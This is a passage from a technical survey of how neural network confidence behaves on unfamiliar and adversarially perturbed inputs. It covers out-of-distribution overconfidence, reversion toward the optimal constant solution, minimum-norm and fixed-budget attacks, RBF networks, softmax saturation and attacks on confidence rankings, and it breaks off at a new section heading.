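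Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained networks on four image datasets and tested them on other collections of images. Mean confidence fell in all 15 pairings, but by widely varying amounts. The MNIST network's mean confidence fell from 99.1% on digits to 49.2% on grey versions of CIFAR-10 photographs. The CIFAR-10 network's fell only from 94.9% to between 73.8% and 80.0%. A threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images also accepted 67% to 78% of the unfamiliar ones.

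Results for noise vary just as much. On MNIST networks, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured a mean confidence of 91% for Gaussian noise and 83% for uniform noise, while Hein and colleagues measured 46.3% for blurred noise. Hein and colleagues also penalized large weights, which reduces overconfidence. The 92.8% that Goodfellow and colleagues found for noise in 2014 is therefore near the top of the range.

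Softmax confidence nevertheless remained a common way to detect unfamiliar inputs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as a baseline that was not trivial to beat, although better methods existed by then. In one case reported in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), a softmax confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 34.7% of unfamiliar ones, and an improved score cut that share to 4.3%.

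### The optimal constant solution

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, a paper published at a conference in 2024, propose a general rule behind these results. As high-dimensional inputs become less familiar, a network's outputs tend to move toward one constant value, which is often close to the optimal constant solution (OCS). This is the best single output the network could give if it never saw the input:

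OCS = the constant f that minimizes (1/N) × [L(f, y₁) + L(f, y₂) + … + L(f, y_N)]

Here L is the training loss and y₁ to y_N are the labels of the N training examples. With cross-entropy loss, the OCS is the frequency of each class in the training data. If half of the training pictures are cats, 30% are dogs and 20% are foxes, a constant output of 50%, 30% and 20% has an average loss of 1.03. Equal thirds would give 1.10, and 90% for cats with 5% for each of the others would give 1.55.

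For a network trained with squared error to predict a number, the OCS is the average training label. A network can also learn to predict a mean and a variance by training on the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which penalizes labels that are improbable under the predicted bell curve. The OCS is then the mean and variance of all the training labels. That variance is usually much larger than what the network predicts for a familiar input, so reverting to the OCS again means greater uncertainty.

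In classification, reversion lowers confidence only if no class dominates the training data. If 95% of the pages used to train a phishing detector are harmless, the OCS is 95% confidence in "harmless". A phishing page that caused complete reversion would then be misclassified as harmless with 95% confidence.

### How the signal shrinks

Kang and colleagues propose the following mechanism. The features in it are the numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next.

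1. Training produces weight matrices of low rank, or nearly so. Such a matrix responds to only a few directions in the space of features, and the features of training inputs lie mostly in those directions.
2. The features of an unfamiliar input point partly in other directions. The matrix multiplies that part by almost zero, so the layer's output is smaller.
3. The same happens in later layers, and the part of the signal that depends on the input becomes weaker with each one.
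4. The biases do not depend on the input and do not shrink. They therefore come to determine the output.
5. The output that the biases produce on their own is close to the OCS.

In the example with cats, dogs and foxes, biases of −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61 in the last layer give the class frequencies of 50%, 30% and 20%. If a familiar picture of a cat adds 5 to the cat logit, confidence is 99.3%. If an unusual picture of a cat produces a signal a fifth as strong, it adds 1 and confidence is 73%. With no signal, confidence is 50%.

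The researchers looked for each part of this mechanism in a small MNIST network given rotated digits and a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network given noisy pictures. As the rotation or noise increased, the product of weights and features in the later layers became smaller, and a smaller share of the features lay in the main directions of the weight matrix. With the features in a late layer set to zero, the calculated output closely matched the OCS. The researchers found the same trends in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested on sketches and artistic renditions. Normalization layers, which rescale the features inside a network, did not change the pattern in the smaller networks.

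### What the theorem proves

Kang and colleagues' formal analysis covers two-class ReLU networks without biases, trained by gradient flow on inputs with norm at most 1. They first prove that, with enough training data, a network that fits the data with a large margin also has large features on new inputs from the training distribution.

Their main theorem assumes that a smaller network could already fit the training data. Training a deeper and wider network then leads to weight matrices close to rank one, so in each layer only a single direction matters. If, in any one layer, the features of unfamiliar inputs have an average component of at most c along that direction, the average size of the final output is at most about

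C₀ × (c + C₂^(−1/L) × √((L + 1)/L))

where L is now the number of layers, and C₀ and C₂ are constants. This is a conditional result. It does not prove that unfamiliar inputs have a small component c. Kang and colleagues offer that as a hypothesis, on the ground that training never optimizes the network for such inputs. Their proof also requires gradient flow to reach the best solution of the margin problem, while the earlier results on which they build guarantee only a stationary point, where no small change brings a first-order improvement.

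The second term in the bound is a further weakness, because it remains even if c is zero and approaches C₀ in very deep networks. All inputs satisfy that limit anyway, since they have length at most 1 and the layers together can lengthen them by at most a factor of C₀. An intermediate step of the proof contains a tighter term that falls to zero with depth, so the idea is stronger than the final formula suggests.

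Small features also do not guarantee low confidence, because training keeps enlarging the logits. Suppose the margins of the closest training examples grow as in the linear case, from 6.9 after 1,000 steps to 13.8 after a million, and unfamiliar inputs always produce outputs a tenth as large. Confidence on the unfamiliar inputs then rises from 67% to 80%.

A separate result applies when one bias is added to the last layer. With labels of +1 and −1, this bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples with the smallest margin. The bias approximates the OCS only if those few examples have the same class proportions as the whole training set.

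### The experiments and their limits

Kang and colleagues tested the hypothesis on seven image datasets, including photographs, faces and skin lesions, and one dataset of Amazon reviews. The unfamiliar data included corrupted pictures, drawings, skin images from other countries and reviews by other users. The researchers used three losses: cross-entropy, squared error and Gaussian negative log-likelihood. The image models were convolutional networks, and the text model was DistilBERT, a small transformer.

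The researchers measured how unfamiliar a dataset was by training a simple second classifier, the discriminator, to tell that dataset apart from the training data. The dataset's score was the average probability the discriminator gave to the correct source. A score of 0.5 means the two datasets are indistinguishable, and 1 means perfect separation. They then measured the average distance between the main network's predictions and the OCS. They used squared error for models trained with squared error, and for the others they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

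As the score rose, predictions moved closer to the OCS, fairly consistently across losses, architectures and types of unfamiliar data. The Gaussian models provide the most informative evidence because their predicted variance rose on less familiar inputs. If all outputs had simply shrunk, the variance would have fallen.

The evidence is more limited for transformers than for convolutional networks. It comes only from the Amazon reviews, and Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that mistakes tend to have lower confidence even on familiar data, so this selection could produce part of the trend by itself.

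The discriminator is also an imperfect measure. If a test set contained only one type of picture from a varied training set, the discriminator could easily recognize the test set, even though the network might classify its pictures well. The distance to the OCS is informative only if the datasets have similar class proportions.

Confidence can also move toward the optimal constant solution (OCS) without reaching it. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a classifier that fully reverted to the OCS would have 10% confidence. Hein and colleagues measured a drop from 94.9% to between 73.8% and 80.0%, which is only 18% to 25% of the way to 10%.

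Kang and colleagues also used reversion to make a model abstain. They trained a network to predict a reward of +1 for choosing the right class, −4 for choosing a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for choosing any given class is (1 − 9 × 4)/10 = −3.5, so the OCS favors abstention. On four datasets, this model abstained more often as inputs became less familiar. A standard classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training data. The two models earned similar rewards on familiar inputs, but the reward model earned more on unfamiliar ones.

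Two papers from 2026 bear on the reversion claim, though neither repeats these experiments. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, study networks that classify table rows using labelled examples supplied with the query. Their failure detector briefly retrains the last part of the network to contradict its original predictions on a new batch while staying accurate on familiar examples. They argue that these two goals conflict less on shifted data because the network is less certain there, and the conflict was smaller on nine of ten datasets. However, the strength of the signal depended on how much the shift reduced accuracy rather than on the size of the shift. The unfamiliarity that a discriminator measures may therefore be the wrong quantity to track.

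In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) found, by contrast, that ensembles of deep networks were confidently wrong about a constructed mathematical function when queried far from the training data. This result does not refute the hypothesis of Kang and colleagues, which is limited to high-dimensional inputs such as images, but it shows that not all neural networks exhibit reversion.

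### Why an attack can reverse the shrinkage

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. The first was an MNIST classifier given digits altered by the fast gradient sign method. The discriminator could tell these from ordinary digits, yet the classifier's predictions were further from the OCS, and its features larger in every layer, than on ordinary digits. The second was a model that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs moved its predictions toward the OCS, but impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, moved them away and enlarged the features. The model also predicted higher ages as this noise increased. The researchers suggest that it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

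Features shrink as they pass through a layer if they point in directions that have little effect on its output. A gradient-based attack changes the features in directions that do affect the output. For example, a layer with the rank-one weight matrix W = s·u·vᵀ multiplies the features' component along v by s and outputs the result along u. Changes perpendicular to v do not affect the output, so the gradient of any loss with respect to the features is a multiple of v. In a complete network, the attack follows this direction only approximately, because the attacker changes pixels rather than features and must keep the change within a norm limit. Even so, the attack adds to the component that the theorem requires to be small.

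Confidence also depends on the size of the change, as it does for a linear classifier. A change that only cancels the original component leaves the network's output uncertain, while a change more than twice that size produces a stronger signal for the wrong class than the original component gave for the right one.

An attacker can start from an image that the network classifies with low confidence and alter it to raise the confidence. Hein and colleagues did this with blurred noise, on which their MNIST network averaged 46.3% confidence. They used projected gradient descent to change each pixel by at most 0.3, and mean confidence rose to 100.0%, although the images still had no structure resembling a digit. Low average confidence on unfamiliar images therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can search the images near them.

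### Radial basis function networks

A radial basis function (RBF) network becomes less confident by construction as the input moves away from the centers stored in its units. Each unit has one center, and its response is typically exp(−γr²), where r is the input's distance from that center and γ sets how quickly the response falls. With γ = 1, the response is 100% at the center, 37% at a distance of 1 and 1.8% at a distance of 2. A linear unit instead responds more strongly the further the input moves in the direction of its weights.

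In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a shallow RBF network on MNIST with the fast gradient sign method and ε = 0.25. The network misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits. Its mean confidence was 1.2% on these mistakes and 60.6% on unaltered digits. The network also gave no class a probability above 50% on any of 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise, while a linear softmax classifier did so on 59.8% of them.

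The RBF network's 1.2% confidence is not comparable with the maxout network's 97.6% in the same experiments. Goodfellow and colleagues do not define confidence separately for the RBF network, but 1.2% cannot be the highest probability in a ten-class softmax, which is always at least 10%. Their formula is an exponential for each class, so the 1.2% is presumably one class's own score, and these scores need not sum to 1. If one class scored 1.2% and each of the other nine scored 0.1%, dividing by the total would turn the 1.2% into 57%.

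Hein and colleagues proved a bound that does apply to softmax. Their network places an RBF unit on every training example, and the logit of each class is a weighted sum of the units' responses. Every class probability is within τ of 1/K if the distance r from the input to the nearest training example satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) × ln(A / ln(1 + Kτ))

where K is the number of classes. To find A, take two classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights over all units, and choose the pair with the largest sum. The proof is short. Every unit's response is at most exp(−γr²), so no two logits can differ by more than A × exp(−γr²), and softmax turns nearly equal logits into nearly equal probabilities.

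With ten classes, A = 100 and γ = 1, every probability is between 9% and 11% once the input is at least 2.64 from all training examples. With γ = 0.1, the required distance is 8.3. An attacker who changes every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.25 moves it by 7, which could be far enough for the bound to apply in the first network but not in the second. However, a large γ can also lower confidence on genuine new digits, which may also lie more than 2.64 from every training example. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly note that RBF units are not invariant to any significant transformation of the input and so generalize poorly.

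Adding layers that learn better features might solve this problem, but such networks have been hard to train. An RBF response is almost flat far from its center. With γ = 1, its slope at a distance of 4 is less than a millionth, so a loss that acts on the response has almost no gradient there. Goodfellow and colleagues tried several deep networks with quadratic units, including RBF networks. Every model that resisted the attack had a high error rate on its training data.

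*Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra, 2018) describes how RBF output layers disappeared from deep learning. LeNet5, an early network for reading characters, had one, but its designers needed several adjustments tuned to MNIST to keep the gradients from vanishing. Later researchers replaced the RBF layer with softmax, which trained faster and was slightly more accurate.

Habib Zadeh and colleagues avoided the flat exponential by training on the distances themselves. Their loss reduces each input's distance to the center of its class and increases its distance to the other centers until each is at least a fixed distance away. The best network trained with this loss was 99.22% accurate on MNIST, against 99.06% for an ordinary convolutional network. It could also reject any input that was too far from every center.

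They then attacked 100 test digits, aiming for each of the nine wrong classes in turn. They set the rejection threshold so that accuracy on unaltered digits was 98%. With a single gradient step, the attack reached an average of 0.79 wrong classes per digit on the RBF network and 1.80 on the ordinary one. With many small steps, the RBF network did worse, averaging 3.93 against the ordinary network's 1.03, although the attack had to change the digits more than three times as much. Adding random noise during training reduced the RBF network's average to 0.76, and a stricter threshold, which lowered accuracy to 95%, reduced it to 0.03. The comparison favors the RBF network because the ordinary network could not reject inputs.

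These results come from MNIST alone, and the RBF layer protects only the last stage of the network. The earlier layers are ordinary, so a small change to the image can still shift the features a long way, possibly close to the center of a wrong class. Hein and colleagues' bound gives no guarantee in that case, because it is based on distance between images rather than learned features.

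## The view that the attacker's objective and budget decide

On this third view, a network has no default way of failing, and the confidence of its errors depends mainly on the attacker's objective and budget. An attacker who wants the smallest change that produces a wrong label stops just past the decision boundary, where confidence is usually low. If the attacker instead maximizes the loss within a budget, the search continues beyond the boundary and often ends in a confident error. A figure for the confidence of adversarial errors therefore means little without the attack and budget that produced it. The size of the network's logits also affects confidence, because it determines how quickly confidence rises again past the boundary.

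### The smallest change that works

Szegedy and colleagues, who reported adversarial examples in deep networks in 2013, looked for the closest picture that a network assigns to a chosen wrong class t. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the problem as

minimize ‖δ‖₂² such that the network assigns x + δ to class t

with every pixel kept between 0 and 1. The condition either holds or fails, so it gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore minimized a sum instead:

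c × ‖δ‖₂² + L(θ, x + δ, t)

The loss L is low when the network is confident in class t, so minimizing the second term alone would produce a confident error. The first term penalizes distance from the original picture. The attack tries many values of c and keeps the one that gives the closest adversarial example. This example tends to lie near the boundary because a picture deeper inside the wrong class is usually farther from the original.

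Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, calculate the distance to the boundary directly. For a linear classifier with two classes and margin f(x) = w·x + b, the smallest L2 change that reaches the boundary is

δ = −f(x) × w / ‖w‖₂²

In the L∞ norm, every pixel instead changes by |f(x)| / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). For the hypothetical 784-pixel classifier used earlier, this is 4/39.2 = 0.102. The fast gradient sign method changes the pixels in the same directions, but it changes each one by the attacker's chosen ε, while DeepFool calculates the change needed to reach the decision boundary.

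A deep network requires several rounds:

1. Compute the network's scores and their gradients at the current picture.
2. Treat the network as linear and calculate the distance to the boundary with each other class.
3. Move to the nearest boundary.
4. Repeat until the predicted class changes, then multiply the whole perturbation by 1.02 to make sure that it crosses.

In the linear example, the extra 2% takes the margin from 0 to −0.08, and the classifier has 52% confidence in the wrong class.

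Attackers who see only labels also often end up near the decision boundary, but they approach it from the misclassified side. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a comparison of black-box attacks, describes how such an attack starts with an input that the network misclassifies and gradually moves it closer to the clean one. The network may misclassify the starting input with high confidence, but confidence should fall as the input approaches the boundary.

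### The highest loss within a budget

A fixed-budget attack, such as projected gradient descent, swaps the goal and the constraint by maximizing L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The loss keeps rising past the decision boundary, so crossing it does not end the attack. With two classes, the loss is 0.69 at the boundary, 2.3 when confidence in the wrong class is 90%, and 4.6 when it is 99%.

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) calls this kind of attack "maximum-confidence", referring to confidence in the wrong class. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls it "minimum-confidence", referring to confidence in the true class. The second name is more accurate when there are many classes, because cross-entropy depends only on the true class's probability.

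The two kinds of attack produce perturbations of very different sizes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked GoogLeNet with DeepFool and found that the perturbation's L2 norm averaged 0.19% of the image's. With the fast gradient sign method, it averaged 4.7%, about 25 times as much. Part of the difference comes from the cruder direction of a single gradient step. Another part comes from the budget, which was the smallest ε that fooled the network on 90% of the images, so images that needed a smaller ε were perturbed more than necessary.

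Researchers often prefer minimum-change attacks for a practical reason unrelated to confidence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that one run gives the success rate for every budget, because the researcher can sort the resulting examples by distance. A maximum-loss attack needs a new run for each budget, unless the researcher searches for the smallest successful budget on each picture.

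### The Carlini and Wagner margin

Carlini and Wagner turned the stopping point into a setting. Their attack minimizes ‖δ‖₂² + c × f(x + δ), where

f(x′) = max(largest logit other than zₜ − zₜ, −κ)

Until the target class t leads every other class by κ (kappa), increasing its lead lowers f. Once the lead reaches κ, f stays at −κ and only the size of the perturbation still affects the objective. *CAAD 2018* (2018) gives an untargeted version, max(margin, −κ) in the terms used here, so the attacker specifies how negative the margin must be.

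With two classes, a lead of κ gives a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−κ)). With K classes, the lowest possible confidence is 1/(1 + (K − 1) × e^(−κ)), which occurs when all the other classes are tied.

| κ | Two classes | Ten classes, at least | 1,000 classes, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 2.2 | 90% | 50% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.3% | 12.9% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.96% | 95.7% |

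These minimums apply to the targeted attack. The untargeted version guarantees less, because several wrong classes may be tied for the lead.

Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 in their main experiments. According to the 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, any slight further change to examples made with this setting may restore the original label. Even saving the image can weaken the attack, because each pixel has to be rounded to one of 256 values. Carlini and Wagner sometimes had to adjust pixels one at a time afterwards to correct for the rounding.

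An attacker therefore has reasons to seek a larger margin. In *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs* (2019), the attacker disguises malicious network traffic, but delays in transit alter the timing of the packets. The researchers therefore asked for a logit 0.2 past the boundary, which gives 55% confidence that the traffic is harmless. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) raised κ to 5 because examples made with κ = 0 failed to get past a check on confidence.

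Another reason to seek high-confidence errors is to fool a network that the attacker cannot inspect. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST and attacked one of them. The share of examples that also fooled the other rose linearly as κ, the attack's confidence parameter, went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%.

The κ setting alone does not determine measured confidence. In experiments on CIFAR-10, *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found low confidence on the errors at κ = 0, as expected. A κ of about 10 could produce almost 100% confidence when the attack was very strong. The highest average confidence, however, came at a κ of about 1,000, and larger values did not raise it. Few networks are likely to produce a lead of 1,000, so at such settings the limit in f may never take effect, in which case confidence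 depends on c and on how long the attack runs.

### One input on a straight path

The same linear classifier has a margin that starts at 4 and falls by 39.2 per unit of the budget ε. The table compares this classifier with a second one whose weights and bias are twice as large.

| ε | Margin | Confidence | Margin, weights doubled | Confidence, weights doubled | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
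| 0 | 4.0 | 98.2% | 8.0 | 99.97% | Right |
| 0.046 | 2.2 | 90% | 4.4 | 98.8% | Right |
| 0.074 | 1.1 | 75% | 2.2 | 90% | Right |
| 0.102 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% | Boundary |
| 0.130 | −1.1 | 75% | −2.2 | 90% | Wrong |
| 0.158 | −2.2 | 90% | −4.4 | 98.8% | Wrong |
| 0.250 | −5.8 | 99.7% | −11.6 | 99.999% | Wrong |

On the same image and network, an attacker with a budget of 0.08 can only lower the network's confidence. An attacker with a budget of 0.12 can change the label, but the error will have a confidence of about 67%. Above 0.158, the attacker can choose between an uncertain error and a confident one.

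Confidence stays below 90% while the margin is between 2.2 and −2.2, so the width of the low-confidence band is 4.4 divided by the rate at which the margin falls. The band is 0.112 wide for the first classifier and 0.056 wide for the second, although both predictions change at 0.102.

Longer training has a similar effect if it only enlarges the logits. In the theory of Soudry and colleagues, the smallest margins roughly double between 1,000 and a million steps, which would halve the band. An attack that stops exactly at the boundary would still end at 50% confidence, but one that goes 0.028 further would end at 90% instead of 75%. However, training can also move the boundary. Lyu and Li found that long training increased the distance to it in their MNIST networks, so some budgets that had been large enough to reach a wrong class would no longer be.

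Very large logits can make even a minimum-change attack end in a confident error. DeepFool goes past the boundary by 2% of the distance from the starting point to the boundary. If the weights in the example were 100 times larger, the same change to the picture that gave 52% confidence before would move the margin from 400 to −8, which means 99.97% confidence in the wrong class.

Carlini and Wagner studied a real case of this kind. Defensive distillation trains a network on the output probabilities of another network, with all logits divided by a temperature T. At test time the network skips this division, so the logits are much larger. At T = 100, their absolute values summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. The inventors of defensive distillation had reported that attacks succeeded 91% of the time at T = 1 and only 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack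 succeeded every time, and the average change it needed on MNIST was uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). The boundary had barely moved, and the older attacks had failed because the gradients of the softmax output were so small that the computer rounded them to zero.

### Where real networks leave the straight line

Goodfellow and colleagues followed the logits of one picture and found that they formed nearly straight segments. Carlini and Wagner repeated this test with their own attack on the first 1,000 test pictures of both MNIST and CIFAR-10. As they moved in a straight line from each original to its adversarial version, the logit of the target class rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The path example is therefore a fair description of a minimum-change attack, though such attacks go only as far as the boundary.

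This account works less well for large budgets. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, attacked 6,466 image networks of different designs with the fast gradient sign method. On CIFAR-10, the mean confidence of wrong predictions at first rose with the budget ε, as it would along a straight path, but fell again at larger values. This is probably because the attack computes its gradient at the original image, and that direction becomes less useful farther away. The average could also fall because a larger ε fools more images, some of which have only just crossed the decision boundary. Projected gradient descent recomputes the gradient at every step, so the first problem should affect it less.

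Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, compared two attacks on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist them. One was a cross-entropy attack, and the other was their own attack, Jitter, which adds random noise to the network's outputs so that the search explores more directions. Both could change each pixel by up to 8/255. The average margin reached zero 42% of the way from the original picture to the final one with the cross-entropy attack, and 63% of the way with Jitter. With Jitter, the margin hardly changed near the original picture before it began to fall. A direction that barely changes the margin at first can therefore still lead to an error, which a linear extrapolation from the first gradient would miss.

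The objective also helps explain the late crossing. Once Jitter finds an error, it shrinks the perturbation while keeping the image misclassified. Across 19 networks, its perturbations had an average L2 length of 0.19, compared with 0.52 for cross-entropy. Two attacks with the same budget can therefore stop at different distances from the original image.

### What softmax hides

A confidence near 100% is a poor measure of how far an attack has gone. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, a two-class probability rounds to exactly 1 once one logit exceeds the other by more than about 17, so widening the gap further doesn't change the displayed confidence.

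Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, demonstrated this with three altered versions of a picture of an arctic fox. A 50-layer ImageNet network labelled all three "radio" with a confidence of 1, although their top logits were about 100, 500 and 4,000. The second-highest logit never exceeded about 40. The highest logit for any genuine picture in the ImageNet validation set was about 52. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) uses such unusually large logits to detect attacks.

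Low confidence can be just as misleading. Ozbulak and colleagues also altered a picture of an apple to raise the logits of two classes together. The network again answered "radio", and its confidence fell as the logits rose:

| Picture | Top logit | Second logit | Third logit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (apple) | 19 | 16 | 4 | 95% |
| Altered, version 1 | 39 | 38 | 7 | 75% |
| Altered, version 2 | 190 | 189 | 10 | 71% |
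| Altered, version 3 | 523 | 522 | 14 | 57% |

The logits in the table are rounded. A confidence of 57% corresponds to a lead of only about 0.3, so the top two classes have almost equal probability. If both are wrong, the logit for "apple" is at least 500 below the top one. A slight further change might swap the top two classes, but it would not restore the correct classification. This example is therefore very different from one made with κ = 0, although both have low confidence.

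Ozbulak and colleagues also measured strength by transfer. They made about 2,000 adversarial examples on one network and tested at each step whether they also fooled a second. When the attack raised the logit of a single class, confidence reached 100% almost immediately, while transfer kept improving for many more steps. When it raised the logits of two classes, confidence stayed near 60% as transfer rose. Both experiments dropped the examples that had not transferred after 500 steps, so they do not show how often transfer succeeds. The attack also had no limit on the size of the change, apart from keeping pixel values valid, and an attack with a small budget may not be able to produce logits in the thousands.

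Saturation can also make a cross-entropy attack miss errors that another objective would find within the same budget, which can lead a researcher to conclude that those errors are out of reach. One of the 19 networks that Schwinn and colleagues tested had unusually large logits. A cross-entropy attack left it with 19.1% accuracy, while the same search procedure with a Carlini–Wagner loss, which works on the logits directly, reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Another network had logits close to zero and kept 52.3% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack, but only 7.5% under Jitter, which rescales the logits first.

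The second network also shows a limit to the attacker's control. It was one of two networks whose most confident prediction had a probability below 51%. If its logits remain that small under attack, an attacker cannot produce a 90% confident error with any objective.

### Confidence measured by attack and budget

Few papers report how confidence is distributed among successful adversarial examples, and even fewer compare it across losses and budgets. Jung and colleagues come closest, having recorded each network's mean confidence in right and wrong predictions under four attacks, including projected gradient descent and Square Attack, a black-box method that lowers the margin by random search. Their published plots of confidence under attack show only means, and only for the fast gradient sign method. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) contains full histograms for MNIST and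 CIFAR-10, in which successful examples against networks with standard adversarial training generally had high confidence.

Recent work still mostly judges attacks by how often they succeed. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) tested attacks on two image networks with a nominal budget of 8/255. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on every image, while projected gradient descent succeeded on 95% for one network and 89% for the other. Judging the attacks by the confidence of the errors they cause could reverse this ranking. With κ = 0, Carlini–Wagner would leave most of its errors near the decision boundary, while projected gradient descent would push its errors as far past the boundary as the budget allowed.

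*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) varied the budget from 2/255 to 32/255 on networks that classify medical images. White-box success rates stayed between 93.1% and 94.1% for convolutional networks and between 99.5% and 100% for vision transformers. The larger budgets may still have greatly changed the confidence of the errors. If an image crosses the decision boundary by a budget of 2/255 and its margin keeps falling at the same rate, then at 32/255 the margin is negative and at least 15 times its original size. The results of Jung and colleagues give reason to doubt that the margin keeps falling at a constant rate over that range, and success rates cannot show whether it does.

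Single examples show that an attack's name is also a poor guide to how confident the resulting error will be. In the MNIST demonstration in *MiniFool* (2025), a network labels an altered nine as a four with 93% confidence and gives the nine only 6%, although the attack is based on minimization and might be expected to stop at the decision boundary. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) does count examples by confidence and budget, but its attack mostly preserves the correct label.

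Attackers can also choose an objective that favors a particular kind of confidence. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) studies a detector that rotates, blurs or brightens a picture and checks whether the network's answer stays the same. The paper's adaptive attack raises the cross-entropy loss while penalizing any change in the predicted class or its confidence under those transformations. It therefore favors wrong answers that remain stable, unlike a plain maximum-loss attack with the same budget.

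## Is it easier to lower confidence or to raise it?

When an attack starts from a prediction at 80% or 90% confidence, lowering the confidence by ten percentage points takes fewer attempts than raising it by ten. Much of the difference comes from softmax, because going from 90% to 99% takes a larger change in the logits than going from 90% to 80%. The evidence comes mainly from attacks that change a network's confidence but not its predicted classes, so the results do not depend on whether the attacker can cause a misclassification.

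### Reversing the ranking of predictions

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, describe an attack that can make a network more confident in its wrong predictions than in its right ones. They call it ACE, for Attack on Confidence Estimation. It moves correctly classified pictures toward the decision boundary and misclassified ones away from it:

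1. Compute the gradient of the network's confidence in its predicted class with respect to the input, and keep only the sign for each pixel.
2. If the prediction is right, change every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers confidence. If it is wrong, change every pixel by ε in the direction that raises it.
3. If the predicted class is still the same, stop and use the altered picture.
4. If the class has changed, halve ε and try again from the original picture. After 15 failed attempts, leave the picture as it was.

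This attack is the fast gradient sign method applied to confidence instead of the loss. On the 784-pixel linear classifier used earlier, a change of 0.25 or 0.125 per pixel would alter the predicted class, so the attack would use 0.0625 and lower confidence from 98% to 82%. A finer search could get much closer to the boundary, where confidence is 50%.

The attacker must know the true class of each picture to decide whether to raise or lower the confidence. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that another accurate model could supply it. They also point out that some attackers may not care whether the predictions are correct. Someone who wants a lender to fail could raise the confidence of every loan approval and lower that of every rejection. In the black-box version, the attacker computes the gradient on a set of substitute networks and needs only the predicted label from the network under attack.

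To measure the damage, the researchers rank all predictions by confidence, keep the most confident share and count the errors in it. They then average this error rate over every possible share. The average is low if the wrong predictions are at the bottom of the ranking. EfficientNetB0, one of the networks they tested, misclassifies 22.3% of the pictures in the ImageNet validation set, so a random ranking would give an average of 22.3%. If every wrong prediction ranked above every right one, the average would be

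e + e × ln(1/e) = 0.2233 + 0.2233 × 1.499 = 0.558

where e is the overall error rate. The same calculation for ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network with an error rate of 24.0%, gives a maximum of 58.2%. The table shows the averages that the attack produced. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Starting ε | EfficientNetB0, black-box | EfficientNetB0, white-box | ResNet-50, black-box | ResNet-50, white-box |
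|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.9% | 6.9% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 0.00005 | not tested | 8.1% | not tested | 8.6% |
| 0.0005 | 7.9% | 29.2% | 14.2% | 26.9% |
| 0.005 | 18.5% | 55.3% | 43.7% | 55.5% |
| 0.05 | 30.1% | not tested | 45.7% | not tested |

The white-box attack with ε = 0.005 almost completely reversed EfficientNetB0's ranking of predictions by confidence. A user who kept only the 20% most confident predictions would have received almost only errors, although the network's accuracy was still 77.67%. The black-box attack worked better on ResNet-50 than on EfficientNetB0, probably because all ten substitute networks were also ResNet-50s.

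A change of 0.0005 would disappear if the attacker had to save the picture in 8-bit format, so the results for the smallest budgets apply only to an attacker who can feed exact numbers directly into the network.

Averaging several networks helped only a little. For an ensemble of five ResNet-50s, the average error rate rose from 6.4% to 27.9% under the black-box attack with ε = 0.005. Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, which has a separate output trained to decide which inputs to reject. On CIFAR-10, one version accepted 77.8% of the pictures and was wrong on 0.67% of those. A white-box attack on its softmax confidence with the same ε raised the error rate at that acceptance rate to 8.3%, while attacking the rejection output instead raised it to 7.7%.

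These experiments always combine lowering confidence with raising it, so they don't show which is easier. The ranking could reverse because the right predictions lost a lot of confidence, because the wrong ones gained a lot, or because both changed by a smaller amount.

### Attacks in one direction

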